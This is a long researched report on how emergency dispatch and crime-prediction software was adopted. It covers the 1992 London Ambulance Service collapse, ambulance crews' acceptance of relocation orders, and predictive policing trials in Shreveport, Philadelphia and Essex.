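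The computer itself did not crash until shortly after two in the morning on 4 November. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that took up a little memory, without releasing it, each time the system sent out an ambulance. When the memory ran out, the system froze. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up for the paperless version and nobody had tested it with the printers staff were using. Staff checked the call recordings to make sure they had missed nobody, then went back to pen and paper. The crash caused little disruption at that hour, and it did much less damage than the earlier two days when the computer had worked as its designers intended.

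### Whether the crews were to blame

Managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the system, but the inquiry team found no direct evidence of this. There was circumstantial evidence that some crews had damaged the location equipment or deliberately reported the wrong status, but the team thought false reporting probably did no more harm than poor radio transmission. Datatrak, which supplied the location equipment, said that resistance in London was no greater than elsewhere.

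Some of the crews' apparent disobedience was long-standing practice. If a crew took a different vehicle from the one the software had named, or the station sent another crew, the patient still got an ambulance, but the computer then had the wrong status for two vehicles and raised an exception.

The system's faults caused other lapses. Crews whose messages repeatedly failed to transmit gave up pressing the buttons. Those who arrived late because of a bad allocation faced angry relatives, and the team thought this frustration may have made them report their status less carefully, which would have led to more bad allocations. The crews' conduct therefore worsened the breakdown but is unlikely to have started it, since the same crews had worked with the same equipment in the weeks before.

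In the month before the launch, frustrated crews used voice radio more, which clogged the channels and made more data messages fail. On 26 October the service kept voice traffic to a minimum, and more of the computer's instructions got through. But without voice contact, nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate ones.

### An impartial computer

Managers wanted the system partly because they expected it to be impartial. It would always send the best-placed ambulance, they believed, and so end the custom of letting crews and stations choose which one to send. The inquiry team called them "misguided or naive" for believing that software could make this change by itself.

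The software chose the nearest ambulance regardless of its home station, so each job could take a crew further from base, into streets it didn't know and with a longer drive back at the end of the shift. Crews complained about this, and also said that instructions on a screen were impersonal and deepened the feeling of "them and us". The inquiry heard these complaints in evidence but did not count how many crews shared them.

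The control room lost local knowledge as well. Allocators who had each looked after one part of London now worked across the whole city and sat apart from the colleagues they used to solve problems with. They also lost confidence in the software, often because of what crews told them about it, even though control staff had a favourable view of computers in general.

Relations between managers and staff were already bad. A damaging national pay dispute had ended in 1990, and early the next year the new managers cut 53 of 268 senior and middle management posts. They consulted crews very little about the new way of working, though the unions were also reluctant at first to let their members take part. Much of the training took place long before staff needed it, so by October they had forgotten some of it. Control staff and crews trained separately, and the inquiry team thought joint sessions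 would have helped each group understand how the other's mistakes affected the system.

### Claims about deaths

Press reports at the time suggested that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and NUPE, one of the unions, said that the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". *Safety failure*, a later academic text on computers in medicine, repeats the figure, saying that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives".

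The inquiry team was more careful, writing that only a coroner's court can determine whether a late ambulance caused a death, and that none of the 26 cases coroners had considered since November 1991 had found the service to blame. Those cases cover well over a year, not just the two days in October. They don't rule out harm from the delays, because a long wait can leave a patient worse off without a court ever examining it. Finkelstein and Dowell mention an ambulance that arrived after undertakers had removed the body. That shows a terrible delay, but not that a faster crew would have saved the patient.

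### The replacement of 1996

The inquiry team thought the idea behind the system was sound but expected a full version to take up to four years. It recommended computerising call-taking first and then giving allocators reliable information about their vehicles. It said the service should try out computer-generated proposals only after those steps, and present them as suggestions to an allocator.

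The paper system was not safe either. In June 1994 Nasima Begum, an eleven-year-old with a kidney condition, died after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. The official report on her case criticised the service's management and its almost complete lack of modern technology.

The new system went live in January and February 1996. McGrath, who interviewed staff and observed the control room, reports in *The Golden Circle* that it covered only the first step, call-taking. Call-takers typed details into one of three screens and looked up addresses on the computer, but people still chose the ambulances. The service had first rewired the control room and replaced the emergency telephone system. Its own technical staff then built the software, showing early versions to a group of control-room users and revising them in response. The group deliberately included sceptics because their approval would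 carry weight with colleagues. Developing the three screens took nearly nine months. Staff objected to starting in December, just before New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year, so the service waited until January.

The head of technology left ambulance crews out of the project, restricting it to the 300 people in the control room, an arrangement he called the Golden Circle. He did not tell crews when the system would start. The inquiry had wanted crews to share ownership of any new system. Leaving them out was workable because the software hardly changed their jobs, but it would have been far riskier with software that told them where to go.

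Ambulances reached an average of 16% of emergency calls within eight minutes in 1995 and 36% in the last quarter of 1996. The share reached within 14 minutes rose from 74% to 91% over the same period. The new system was not the only cause of the improvement. Hansard (1994) records an extra £14.8 million for the service in 1994–95, and official recommendations in 1995 included new rosters and having crews wait for calls in their vehicles.

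Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, describe the later implementation as much more successful than the first. But that success is not evidence that better project management would have made automatic allocation work, because the service didn't try automatic allocation again. McGrath reports that staff were still choosing and sending ambulances largely by hand at the end of 2001.

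### What has dated

Some of the causes were limitations of the equipment of the time. Screens took several seconds to fill. Radio channels became overloaded when crews logged on at the start of a shift. The software also slowed down as ambulances became scarce, because it had to search further away. This slowdown was particularly harmful in 1992, but a modern computer can compare every ambulance in a region almost instantly.

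Better location equipment solves only part of the information problem. A map can show that an ambulance is outside a hospital without showing whether its crew is free. Relocation tools are less exposed than assignment tools to a London-style collapse, because a badly placed idle crew doesn't immediately cause callers to ring again.

London's dispatch system failed again, "quite spectacularly", early on New Year's Day 2017, according to Computer Weekly's *CIO interview*. This was the night of the year that staff had worried about in 1995. During another failure, which lasted just under two hours, staff wrote calls down and passed them to crews by radio. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* reports that the service said it had lost no calls. Such a fallback works only if staff have practised it with the equipment they use, and in 1992 nobody had practised with the backup server.

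The inquiry's advice on local knowledge is still useful. It recommended that allocators initially dispatch ambulances over an open radio channel, so that a crew about to come free nearby could say so. Before letting a new assignment tool dispatch ambulances, a service could similarly run it in the background for a few weeks and check its list of free ambulances against what crews report over the radio.

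## Getting ambulance crews to accept a computed move

A dispatcher who relays a computed move can't discipline a crew that takes ten minutes to leave the station, and the crew may see her as someone who just answers phones. Because no patient is waiting yet, whether the crew leaves promptly depends largely on what it thinks of her and of the move.

### How dispatchers get police officers to comply

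The closest study of this problem concerns the police. *Status–Authority Asymmetry between Professions* (Karunakaran, 2021) draws on 24 months of fieldwork and examines how some 911 dispatchers got police officers, who have higher status, to follow their directions when other dispatchers could not.

Some dispatchers privately adapted the workflow to suit officers, and others privately reported an officer's non-compliance to a supervisor, but neither approach increased compliance. Other dispatchers got officers to comply by mentioning a lapse where the officer's whole unit could hear, usually as a joke. The officer then corrected himself because his immediate colleagues now had a reason to doubt him.

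An officer may not care much about a dispatcher's opinion of him, but he cares about the opinion of the colleagues who will back him up on the next call. Neither a private complaint to a supervisor nor a private favour involves those colleagues.

Karunakaran adds in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Truce structures*, that the dispatchers used the open radio channel and that he compared encounters within the same shift. That comparison makes it less likely that officers complied because the night was quiet rather than because of the dispatcher's manner. But dispatchers who feel able to tease an officer on the radio may be the ones officers already liked. A new or unpopular dispatcher who copied them might get no reply, or a harsher joke back.

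Nobody appears to have tested whether teasing ambulance crews in front of colleagues gets them to accept relocations, and it could easily fail. It works only if the colleagues think the crew was wrong to refuse. If they think the software moves everybody about for nothing, they may think better of a crew that stays put. Teasing also needs an audience, and some relocation software sends its orders only to a screen in one vehicle. If a crew refuses because it is too tired to drive safely, it needs a break, and teasing it could be dangerous.

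### Friction between control rooms and crews

Ambulance dispatchers also complain of low standing. In 2014, Coxon, Cropley and colleagues interviewed nine of the 36 permanent dispatch staff at a control room in southern England for *You're never making just one decision*. All nine felt overlooked or misunderstood, and all described difficult relations with other teams. One said of her role, "you're almost like you're a necessity". Another planned to train as a paramedic and called the control room a stepping stone.

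*Partners in Stress* (Taigman, Fraizer and Bassett, 2021) reports a survey of 73 dispatchers and 156 ambulance staff about each other. About 85% of the dispatchers described a troubled relationship, and 90% of the ambulance staff said that dispatchers sometimes caused them stress. These figures are weak evidence of how bad relations are, because the survey asked people what the other side did to cause them stress, those with a grievance were probably more willing to reply, and most colleagues cause some stress sometimes.

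Crews complained most often about dispatchers' attitude and professionalism (37% of responses), followed by improper or inaccurate dispatching (30%). One crew member wrote of dispatchers, "If they don't like you, you run nonstop." When asked what would help, about a fifth wanted dispatchers to understand field work better. Another 17% wanted less favouritism between crews and better "staging", which means holding a crew at a waiting point.

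Dispatchers complained that crews questioned everything without knowing how a control room works. Suzanne Fitzgerald, who trains staff at an English ambulance service, blamed the size of the service more than dislike. She had started in a county control room where crews and dispatchers greeted each other by name. Mergers have since made it part of a service that covers a fifth of England, and she told Taigman and colleagues that people had lost the connection. She suggested showing crews and dispatchers each other's photographs on their screens.

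A participant quoted in *Workplace violence against emergency health care workers* explained that crews have to trust dispatch because only dispatch has already spoken to the people at the scene. A dispatcher who sends a crew to a stabbing can tell them whether the attacker is still there. When she sends them to wait in another town, she usually has only a forecast to offer, which the crew can't check.

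### Two accounts of what a tool does to standing

On one account, a tool protects the dispatcher. If everyone knows that the move came from a rule, crews have less reason to suspect her of sending her friends to the quiet station, and she no longer has to defend the move as her own idea. Crews should then resist an unpopular dispatcher's orders less than before.

American Ambulance, a private company in Fresno, California, built its posting software partly because crews had complained of inconsistent decisions and worried about dispatchers favouring or disliking them. The software now follows documented rules to make about 2,000 deployment decisions a day for more than 100 vehicles. Managers evidently believed the first account strongly enough to spend over a year on development, but there is little evidence here that they were right. The description comes from the company's own entry for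 an innovation award, which gives no figures on complaints, compliance or response times after the change.

The other account is that a tool reduces the dispatcher to passing on the computer's decisions. When a crew asks why it has to leave, she can say only that the computer recommended the move. After a few of these exchanges, the crew may conclude that she doesn't understand her own orders and take her less seriously when she gives an important one. If so, dispatchers who had earned crews' goodwill should lose the most.

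Two of Coxon and colleagues' interviewees give this account some support. Ron, who divided his time between the control room and an ambulance, had seen many crews grow frustrated when orders to go somewhere came up on the screen and "they didn't know why". Sam, who had got to know crews personally, believed they would do a lot more for a dispatcher they knew. That goodwill is harder to use when orders arrive on a screen without a dispatcher's name. But dispatchers ran the control room that sent the orders Ron described, so missing explanations can cause trouble whether or not software chose the move. The London crews who found screen instructions impersonal in 1992 were also receiving instructions that were often wrong.

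The accounts predict different rates of compliance, which a service could check. Suppose two dispatchers order the same number of relocations, and crews carry out 95% of those ordered by the well-liked one and 75% of those ordered by the unpopular one, an average of 85%. If the tool shields the unpopular dispatcher and barely weakens the other's influence, both might end up at 90%. If it reduces them both to relaying its orders, both might end up at 80%. The gap between the dispatchers disappears either way, so a manager who looked only at consistency would count both outcomes as a success.

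No published study seems to have made this comparison, and which account fits probably depends on how the service uses the tool. The software probably protects a dispatcher less if she can override it freely, because a crew told to move can then ask why she overrode it for another crew. Recording a reason for each override would let her answer. The messenger problem should ease if she knows why the software chose the move and has time to explain it to the crew. Both predictions are inferences from how the accounts work.

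### The dispute over street-corner posting

American ambulance crews have been arguing about planned moves for more than forty years. In the early 1980s the consultant Jack Stout promoted "system status management", which means matching the number and position of ambulances to the expected pattern of calls. Crews wait at "posts", which may be stations or street corners, and many came to associate the system with hours of sitting in a parked vehicle. Dispatchers move crews from post to post as other ambulances become busy.

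In 1983 Robert Schultz, a Michigan paramedic, wrote to a trade magazine that Stout's approach ignored crews' need for food and rest on 24-hour shifts. Stout responded in *How Much is Too Much?* (1984) by measuring how crews spent their time in three cities that used his methods.

| Average per hour on duty | Kansas City | Fort Wayne | Tulsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling calls | 16 min | 13 min | 15 min |
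| Moving between posts | 14 min | 4 min | 1 min |
| Meals, fuel and similar | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| At a post | 18 min | 31 min | 32 min |
| Life-threatening calls reached within 8 minutes | 91% | 96% | 81% |

At Kansas City's rate, a crew spent two hours and 48 minutes of a twelve-hour shift driving between waiting posts. In nearly 57% of those moves, the crew got a new assignment, either an emergency or a routine transfer, before arriving. Fort Wayne had better response times with far less driving, though its 96% figure covered only the metropolitan area. Kansas City was harder to serve because it had heavy traffic and posts farther apart, so comparing the two cities can't show how much the moves achieved.

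In late 1983, the ambulance company in Kansas City cut crew moves by about a quarter. According to the city's records, crews had been reaching 93% or 94% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Afterwards the figure stayed close to the 90% minimum. The cut therefore seems to have made perhaps three more in every hundred of the most urgent responses late, though the second period was short and other things may have changed.

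Stout rejected the idea of ending the moves to pay for more crews. He estimated that each move cost at most $3, or less than $30 an hour across the city, and that this would pay for fewer than two extra ambulances round the clock. Stout (1989), in *System Status Management*, put the cost much higher, at $7 to $12 a move, even for services that rarely moved crews. At that price, Kansas City's ten or so moves an hour would have cost $70 to $120, enough for several more ambulances, even allowing for higher wages by 1989.

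His other argument was that Kansas City had already tried fixed stations. It had run 14 ambulances day and night, about 1,000 more ambulance-hours a week than in 1983, and response times were bad enough to prompt a series of damaging newspaper articles. But by his own account, the old company also had no rule against sending its last free ambulance out of town on a routine transfer. A service with fixed stations and sensible rules for routine work might have performed much better.

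The best-known attack is *EMS Myth #7* (HMP Global Learning Network, 2003), in which the emergency physician and former paramedic Bryan Bledsoe wrote that he had found no scientific evidence for the practice. The only published figures he found came from Tulsa, where the average response time fell by 37 seconds, to 6 minutes 9 seconds, while vehicle maintenance costs rose by 46%. He called the gain clinically insignificant. But an average can hide a larger change among the slowest responses. Stout had reported that average response times in his three cities were almost identical, although the share of responses within eight minutes ranged from 81% to 96%.

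Bledsoe also argued that nobody could predict calls reliably from 20 weeks of records, and cited a statistician who thought it would take a century of data. That objection would be fair if the software were meant to predict where the next call would come from, but planning needs only the average demand in each area. Bledsoe himself observed that nursing homes, poor neighbourhoods and busy roads produce more calls.

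His evidence about crews is stronger. Researchers in Ontario found that the province's crews spent 56% of a twelve-hour shift roaming or on standby, not counting calls, after they began working this way. In a survey, 71% of respondents reported more back pain than before, and 93% reported pain or discomfort from sitting in the ambulance. The researchers were also studying vehicle design, so poor seats may account for some of the pain and discomfort.

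Bledsoe believed that the practice also lowered morale and raised staff turnover, but he admitted that he could offer only experience and emotion in support. Penner and Studnek, who defend the practice in *Debunking the Myths of System Status Management*, write as managers of Medic, the ambulance service in Charlotte, North Carolina. They say that their service has balanced performance against crew satisfaction, but they give no data on either. They attribute the harm to managers who use the method incompetently or deliberately push it too far, not to the method itself. That may be true, but if every tired crew is blamed on bad management, no evidence could count against the method.

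Stout conceded more than some of his followers did. After looking at the Kansas City figures, he questioned any shift longer than twelve hours in a busy city that moved its crews aggressively. By 1989 he called moves a scarce resource and warned managers not to waste them.

### When crews are likely to comply

Crews are more likely to accept a move if they aren't moved often. In 1989 Stout wrote that fewer than one move for every four hours an ambulance was on duty rarely caused problems, while more than one every two hours led to "growing frictions between management and labor". Kansas City had been averaging almost one an hour. Stout based these limits on his experience as a consultant, and they may be too high for crews who are used to a home station. Flevoland's crews complained when they were making about 23 moves a day. Even counting only twelve hours for each of its 13 daytime ambulances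 and none at night, that is one move for nearly seven hours of ambulance time.

The moves also have to look useful to crews, which is difficult when most crews never see the emergency that a move was meant to prepare for. In Kansas City, a crew that turned round halfway to a post would probably have remembered a wasted drive, even if the drive brought it closer to the patient. A service could calculate which emergencies crews reached within the target time only because they had been moved, and tell them the result. It would also have to report the moves that made crews late, or crews would be right to distrust the results.

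Some crews can get far more moves than others even when the average is low. An average of fourteen minutes of driving an hour could mean that every crew drives for fourteen minutes, or that half drive for twenty-eight and the rest sit still. American Ambulance's software tracks each crew's downtime and considers it when choosing whom to move. Suppose one crew could cover an empty town in ten minutes but has already moved three times, while another needs thirteen minutes and hasn't moved. Choosing the second crew leaves the town uncovered for three more minutes. This delay increases the risk to patients, and a manager should set a limit on it in advance so that dispatchers don't have to bargain over it on the radio.

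Crews also need rest periods when the software can't move them based on a forecast. Stout examined 51 six-hour periods at night during Kansas City's 24-hour shifts. Crews spent half of that time at a post, but 58% of the time at posts came in stretches of an hour or less. Fatigue guidelines for ambulance services, reported by the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, recommend shifts shorter than 24 hours and the chance to nap on duty. American Ambulance's software adds an hour's pay if a crew misses its 30-minute meal break. This compensates the crew and gives the company a reason to avoid interrupting meals, but it doesn't reduce any safety risk from working hungry.

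Where crews wait matters too. Stout accepted street corners while a service was still working out where its posts should be, usually for the first one to two years. After that, he accepted them only for posts that ambulances occupied for less than four hours a day. He wanted regular posts to have proper facilities for crews. If a crew had to wait in the vehicle for long periods, he wanted it to have heating or cooling and comfortable seats, and thought it should be as attractive as a top manager's office. Bledsoe described a petrol station in Fort Worth where crews often waited. Although the two men disagreed about nearly everything else, both thought crews had a legitimate grievance when they had nowhere decent to wait.

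Even a willing crew will lose patience with orders based on wrong information. One respondent to Taigman and colleagues complained that dispatchers took travel times from Google Maps and ignored traffic and roadworks. In London in 1992, crews whose status messages repeatedly failed to transmit stopped sending them, which made the next orders worse. American Ambulance's software marks an ambulance as arrived when it crosses a boundary drawn around its post, so the crew has one fewer button to press. The vehicle's position doesn't show whether the crew is still cleaning up after the last patient, so crews still need a quick way to correct their status.

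Ron's experience suggests that giving a reason helps. A dispatcher might say, "Dronten's crew is on a cardiac arrest and you're the nearest cover." This takes a few seconds and shows the crew that the move has a purpose. It also lets them correct the dispatcher if they know that Dronten's crew has just come free. No trial seems to have compared relocation orders with and without a reason, so the benefit is an inference from what staff report about unexplained orders.

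Explaining moves over the radio may not be practical in a very busy service. Explaining 23 moves a day at ten seconds each would take under four minutes. If all of American Ambulance's 2,000 daily decisions led to an order, explaining them would take more than five and a half hours. The company manages posting with almost no radio traffic, and a line of text on the vehicle's screen could give the reason instead. But other crews wouldn't hear the exchange, as Karunakaran's method requires.

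Finally, a crew with a good objection needs someone who can act on it. One respondent to Taigman and colleagues described being ignored after telling dispatchers that he or she had reached a limit and needed a break before another assignment or post change. The ambulance company Falck stations an experienced ambulance worker in the control room as a dispatch officer, who must approve every crew reassignment. This gives crews a colleague to appeal to and means the dispatcher doesn't have to argue with them. It may also weaken the dispatcher's standing if crews learn that someone else makes the final decision.

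Crews can raise objections to the rules themselves later, at a meeting. Medic revises its deployment plan with a team drawn from across the service, and it counts moves between posts to reduce them. Such a group could change the rule for everybody when several crews report the same pointless move. By contrast, the accommodation that failed in Karunakaran's study was private. A dispatcher adjusted the work for one officer, whose colleagues had no reason to think the arrangement was fair.

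### Joint training and shadowing

Several services try to improve relations by having staff watch each other work. New ambulance staff at AirLink/VitaLink, a service in North Carolina, spend a full day beside its dispatchers. New ambulance staff at Northwell, a hospital group in the New York area, spend part of their induction in the control room. Taigman and colleagues describe both schemes but do not report whether crews complied more afterwards.

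Time in an ambulance seemed to help the English dispatchers. Sam rode along as a third crew member so that crews would recognise her voice, and found her days easier afterwards. Her employer allowed two of these shifts a year, but they were hard to arrange, so she did much of it in her own time and wondered why it should be her responsibility. Ron could explain control-room decisions to colleagues during a twelve-hour shift, and said that this changed the whole atmosphere. These are two people's accounts of their own efforts, and compulsory ride-alongs might help less, since Sam at least had chosen to do hers. Medical Xpress' *New research highlights experiences of ambulance control workers* (2016) reports that the researchers nevertheless recommended more shadowing on shifts.

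In Copenhagen, the paramedics who assess emergency calls also work part time in a mobile critical care unit as part of their job, according to *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* (Møller, Jensen and colleagues, 2021). Separate logistics staff send the vehicles, so a service that copied this arrangement to improve relocation would need to give the field experience to the people who order the moves.

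Joint training in St. Cloud, Florida, provides some before-and-after figures, although they concern cardiac arrest rather than relocation. For *Improving an Interprofessional Shared Mental Model and Mutual Understanding*, Grant, Iturrrey and colleagues (2026) asked dispatchers, ambulance crews and hospital doctors how well they understood one another's work, then ran a simulated cardiac arrest followed by a joint discussion. Before the training, 31.7% of 60 ambulance staff strongly agreed that they could describe the role of dispatch in a cardiac arrest. Afterward, 64.2% of the 53 who completed it strongly agreed.

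No dispatcher took part in the simulation or the discussion. Crews may have learned about dispatch from material the researchers had gathered earlier, or they may have felt more confident just from having taken a course. Their rating of how well they could describe the hospital's role rose less, from 48.3% to 66%, even though hospital doctors were in the room. Crews who understand what a dispatcher does during a cardiac arrest may still be unwilling to leave a warm station when she tells them to.

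Training can improve a dispatcher's standing with the crews who meet her, but it does little for the status of her occupation. *911 operators' role often undervalued, researchers find* (ASU News, 2025) reports a recommendation to classify 911 staff as first responders and to have them share learning with patrol officers. Northwell goes further in one respect by paying its dispatchers at the same level as its paramedics.

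## Police officers and software that chooses where they patrol

An ambulance crew relocates to be ready for the next call, and the service can time how long the crew takes to reach it. A police officer sent to a quiet block is there to prevent crime by being seen. If nobody breaks into a car that night, that alone doesn't show whether the patrol deterred a thief or there was no thief to deter.

The order also tends to come from an analyst or a commander, who picks the places and gives officers a map, often at the start of a shift, without involving a dispatcher. Once they reach the marked area, officers decide for themselves whether to drive around, question people or chat to shopkeepers. Police call the approach predictive policing. In 2024, Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* described it as a craze of a few years earlier.

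### How crime records become a patrol map

In 2012, analysts at the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, divided the districts in their trial into squares 400 feet wide, roughly the size of a city block. For each square they collected seven inputs. Three were counts of property crimes: in the past six months, in the past 14 days and in the same month a year earlier. The others were calls about disorder, vandalism, juvenile arrests, and whether anyone on probation or parole lived there. The analysts combined them by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event:

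log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + b7x7

Here p is the chance of at least one property crime in the square over the next month, x1 to x7 are the inputs, and b0 to b7 are weights estimated from past months. Squares with a p of 40% to 60% were orange on the map, and those above 60% were red.

These percentages were far too high. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, describes a check against the second half of 2011. Only 25% of high-risk squares had a crime in a given month, so an officer who expected one in a red square would usually have been wrong. The map could still help a commander choose between blocks, because the coloured squares contained 48% of all property crimes.

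*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes HunchLab, a commercial program that the city's police used. Besides past crimes, the program could use inputs such as bus stops, housing density and the day of the week. It fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to several years of records, then fitted another to correct the first one's mistakes, and repeated this several hundred times. It then calculated the expected number of crimes in each 500-foot square for the next eight-hour shift. For the experiment, the program had to pick three squares in every district, however quiet. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had got bored with going back to the same block.

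Essex Police, in England, used no prediction software. Every Thursday, analysts drew a 200-metre-radius circle around each home burglary of the previous seven days, on the theory that burglars return to places where they have succeeded. Officers received the maps in a PowerPoint presentation on Friday.

These methods only rank or mark places by risk. Unlike the coverage rule for ambulances, they don't estimate what an extra unit would add, so the police have to assume that a visit will reduce the risk.

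### Whether officers went where they were sent

The Shreveport department randomly assigned three districts to use the predictive maps, while three similar districts kept their usual maps of recent crimes. Both groups paid officers overtime for extra patrols. The trial ran for 29 weeks from June 2012.

Officers worked more than 1,100 hours on the predictive patrols in each of the first three months. In September the total fell to 410 hours and never recovered. Two of the districts shared a commander and lost staff to illness, injury and holidays. In the third, officers could earn overtime on jobs they preferred, and there were too few air-conditioned cars for the summer. Some officers there also came to feel that driving to another square to ask questions wasted time and fuel and didn't improve their arrest figures.

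The department had planned monthly meetings for commanders to agree on what officers should do in the squares, but never held them. The project team had the police chief's support but no permission to direct the commanders, much like a dispatcher whose crews work for another employer. RAND concluded from interviews and focus groups that officers did patrol the marked squares, but the overtime records can't show how long they stayed there.

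In Philadelphia, the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, supervisors told officers about the squares at roll call and asked them to pay attention to those places when they could. Two other groups did the same and assigned a car to the squares for the whole shift, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The remaining five districts carried on as usual. The property-crime phase ran for three months in the summer of 2015, and a phase on violent crime followed that winter.

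The cars had no location tracking, so observers rode in the back on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. During the property-crime phase, at least half of the cars were in their target areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Officers sometimes had good reasons to be elsewhere, such as making an arrest or helping a colleague. Compliance may have been lower when no observer was in the car. Of the three arrangements, telling officers about the squares only at roll call is the closest to a recommendation that a crew may ignore, but nobody measured how often those officers visited the squares.

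The data from Essex are much better, because every patrol officer wore a GPS device that reported their position about every two minutes. Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni (2018), in *Police Patrols and Crime*, used these signals to study the scheme over 19 months and across more than 6,000 circles. Police presence in a circle rose by about ten minutes a day, a third more than before the burglary. The increase began on the Friday when officers received the map and ended seven days later, which is strong evidence that the map caused it.

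Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni call this very high compliance. Officers had orders to visit each circle "whenever possible" and to stay at least 15 minutes. Ten minutes a day amounts to fewer than five such visits a week. Because the order set no number of visits, no one can calculate the share of instructions that officers carried out, as an ambulance service could for relocations. GPS also can't distinguish an officer on patrol from one writing a report in a parked car.

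### What happened to crime

| | Shreveport | Philadelphia | Essex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Patrols guided by maps of recent crimes | Usual policing | Similar circles from before the scheme |
| Measure of compliance | Overtime hours | Observers in cars | GPS on officers |
| Compliance | Hours fell by almost two-thirds after three months | At least half the cars in target areas for about 3.5 of 8 hours | About ten extra minutes a day per circle |
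| Effect on crime | No significant difference | 31% fewer property crimes with marked cars, not significant | No fall |

Property crime in Shreveport fell by about 40 crimes per district with the predictive maps and 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. With only three districts in each group, chance could easily explain the gap. Both groups also ran extra patrols, so the trial tested whether the predictive map was better than an ordinary one and provides little evidence about whether patrols work.

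The two Shreveport districts that shared a commander did better at first, with property crime 35% lower relative to the matched districts over the first four months, a statistically significant difference. Their officers worked in pairs, didn't have to answer routine calls, and had a sergeant dedicated to the project. Any of these, or the extra hours, may have caused the drop. RAND treats the finding as exploratory.

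Philadelphia's estimated 31% reduction is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The target areas were so small that those in the five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in three months. In a similar group of districts, a 31% reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes. Neither unmarked cars nor roll-call briefings showed any benefit. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's rating site, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects. It also reports a significant rise in violent crime in the roll-call districts, but Ratcliffe and colleagues' own analysis found that the rise was not significant.

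The Essex result is the most informative because of the number of circles. The extra patrols did not reduce crime, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 5%. This result covers only a small increase in patrolling and crime on the same days. Bigger effects have turned up elsewhere. PoliSciData's *When Officers Leave, Crime Rises* summarises a study of patrol cars in Dallas in which a 10% drop in police presence led to 7% more crime. The Week's *Police patrols ‘cut violent crime by more than 70%’* reports that violent crime in Southend-on-Sea, also in Essex, was 74% lower on days with patrols in a 2020 pilot. High compliance in Essex did not guarantee a benefit, and a different kind of patrol might have achieved more.

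### "They know where crime is"

Officers in several cities have dismissed the maps as nothing new. In Shreveport, researchers watched officers look at a new map and remark that they already knew where the hot spots were. Most squares flagged one month were flagged again the next, which supports their view. The officers valued the time to talk to residents and follow up on thefts more than the map.

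*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) draws on researchers' notes of what Philadelphia officers told them during ride-alongs. One officer said the researchers should ask street officers where to put the program's patrol boxes, because "they know where crime is". Others thought prediction was impossible in principle. Two complained that the program had missed a homicide by a block and then failed to move the box there, even though they expected retaliation.

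Yet the same department had used ordinary crime maps for years without much complaint. Those maps drew on the same police records, but officers could interpret them and decide for themselves where to go. Much of the officers' objection to the software was evidently that it took this decision away from them. Ratcliffe and colleagues report complaints about accuracy, missed calls and lost discretion. They don't report complaints that biased crime records distort such maps, which is a matter of public dispute.

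Officers may know where crime happens without patrolling there. One Philadelphia officer with years in her district was surprised at how many of its streets she had never patrolled until the program sent her. Other officers liked having time to get to know people. A department could test whether officers already know where crime happens by asking them to mark the squares where they expect it before they see the software's choices, then counting the crimes in each set.

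Flevoland's dispatchers came to like a tool that often confirmed what they already thought, but it also saved them work at busy moments. The police maps gave officers an extra task, and in Philadelphia that task kept them from work they thought more important. Some grew angrier each time they heard a radio call they couldn't take, because colleagues had to take it instead. The rules allowed them to back up an officer who asked for help, but many didn't understand this early in the trial.

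### When guidance becomes monitoring

Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Managers in both places justified algorithms as more objective and efficient than individual discretion. Staff feared that the software would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted by foot-dragging or by obscuring the data the systems relied on.

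Such resistance is hard to spot in compliance figures. An officer who resents a patrol map can park in the assigned square and do nothing, and a tracker will record a completed visit. If he avoids recording what he does, the next map will be based on worse information. Closer tracking might raise measured compliance while making both the patrols and the predictions less useful.

Location data probably feels more like surveillance when managers use it mainly to check on people. Essex's control room already used GPS signals to send the best-placed officer to an incident, which may have made tracking easier to accept, although Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni did not study officers' opinions. Ambulance dispatchers similarly need to know where all crews are to choose the nearest one. The same records could still cause trouble if a manager used them to discipline crews for leaving a station four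 minutes late.

### The people who explained the predictions

A tool can raise the standing of the person who interprets it for its users. The best evidence comes from the Dutch police, where intelligence officers explained a crime-prediction algorithm's output to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the algorithm's introduction.

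The intelligence officers began as messengers who passed the predictions on, then became interpreters, and finally what Waardenburg and colleagues call curators. Their influence grew at each stage. Nobody involved could see how the algorithm reached its predictions, so managers depended on whoever could explain them plausibly. By the end, the intelligence officers were replacing the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement.

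Managers who thought they were following an algorithm were partly following a colleague's judgment. That may have improved the choice of places, if the intelligence officers knew things the algorithm didn't. But it also brought back the variation between individuals that a shared tool is supposed to reduce, and made it harder to see.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Shreveport. In the two districts with the early success, a crime analyst came to roll call and chose the day's targets with the lieutenant, or alone if the lieutenant was absent. In the third district, the analyst supplied the same kind of map but usually had no part in choosing where officers went. To have influence, an analyst evidently needed a place in the meeting where targets were chosen, as well as access to the software.

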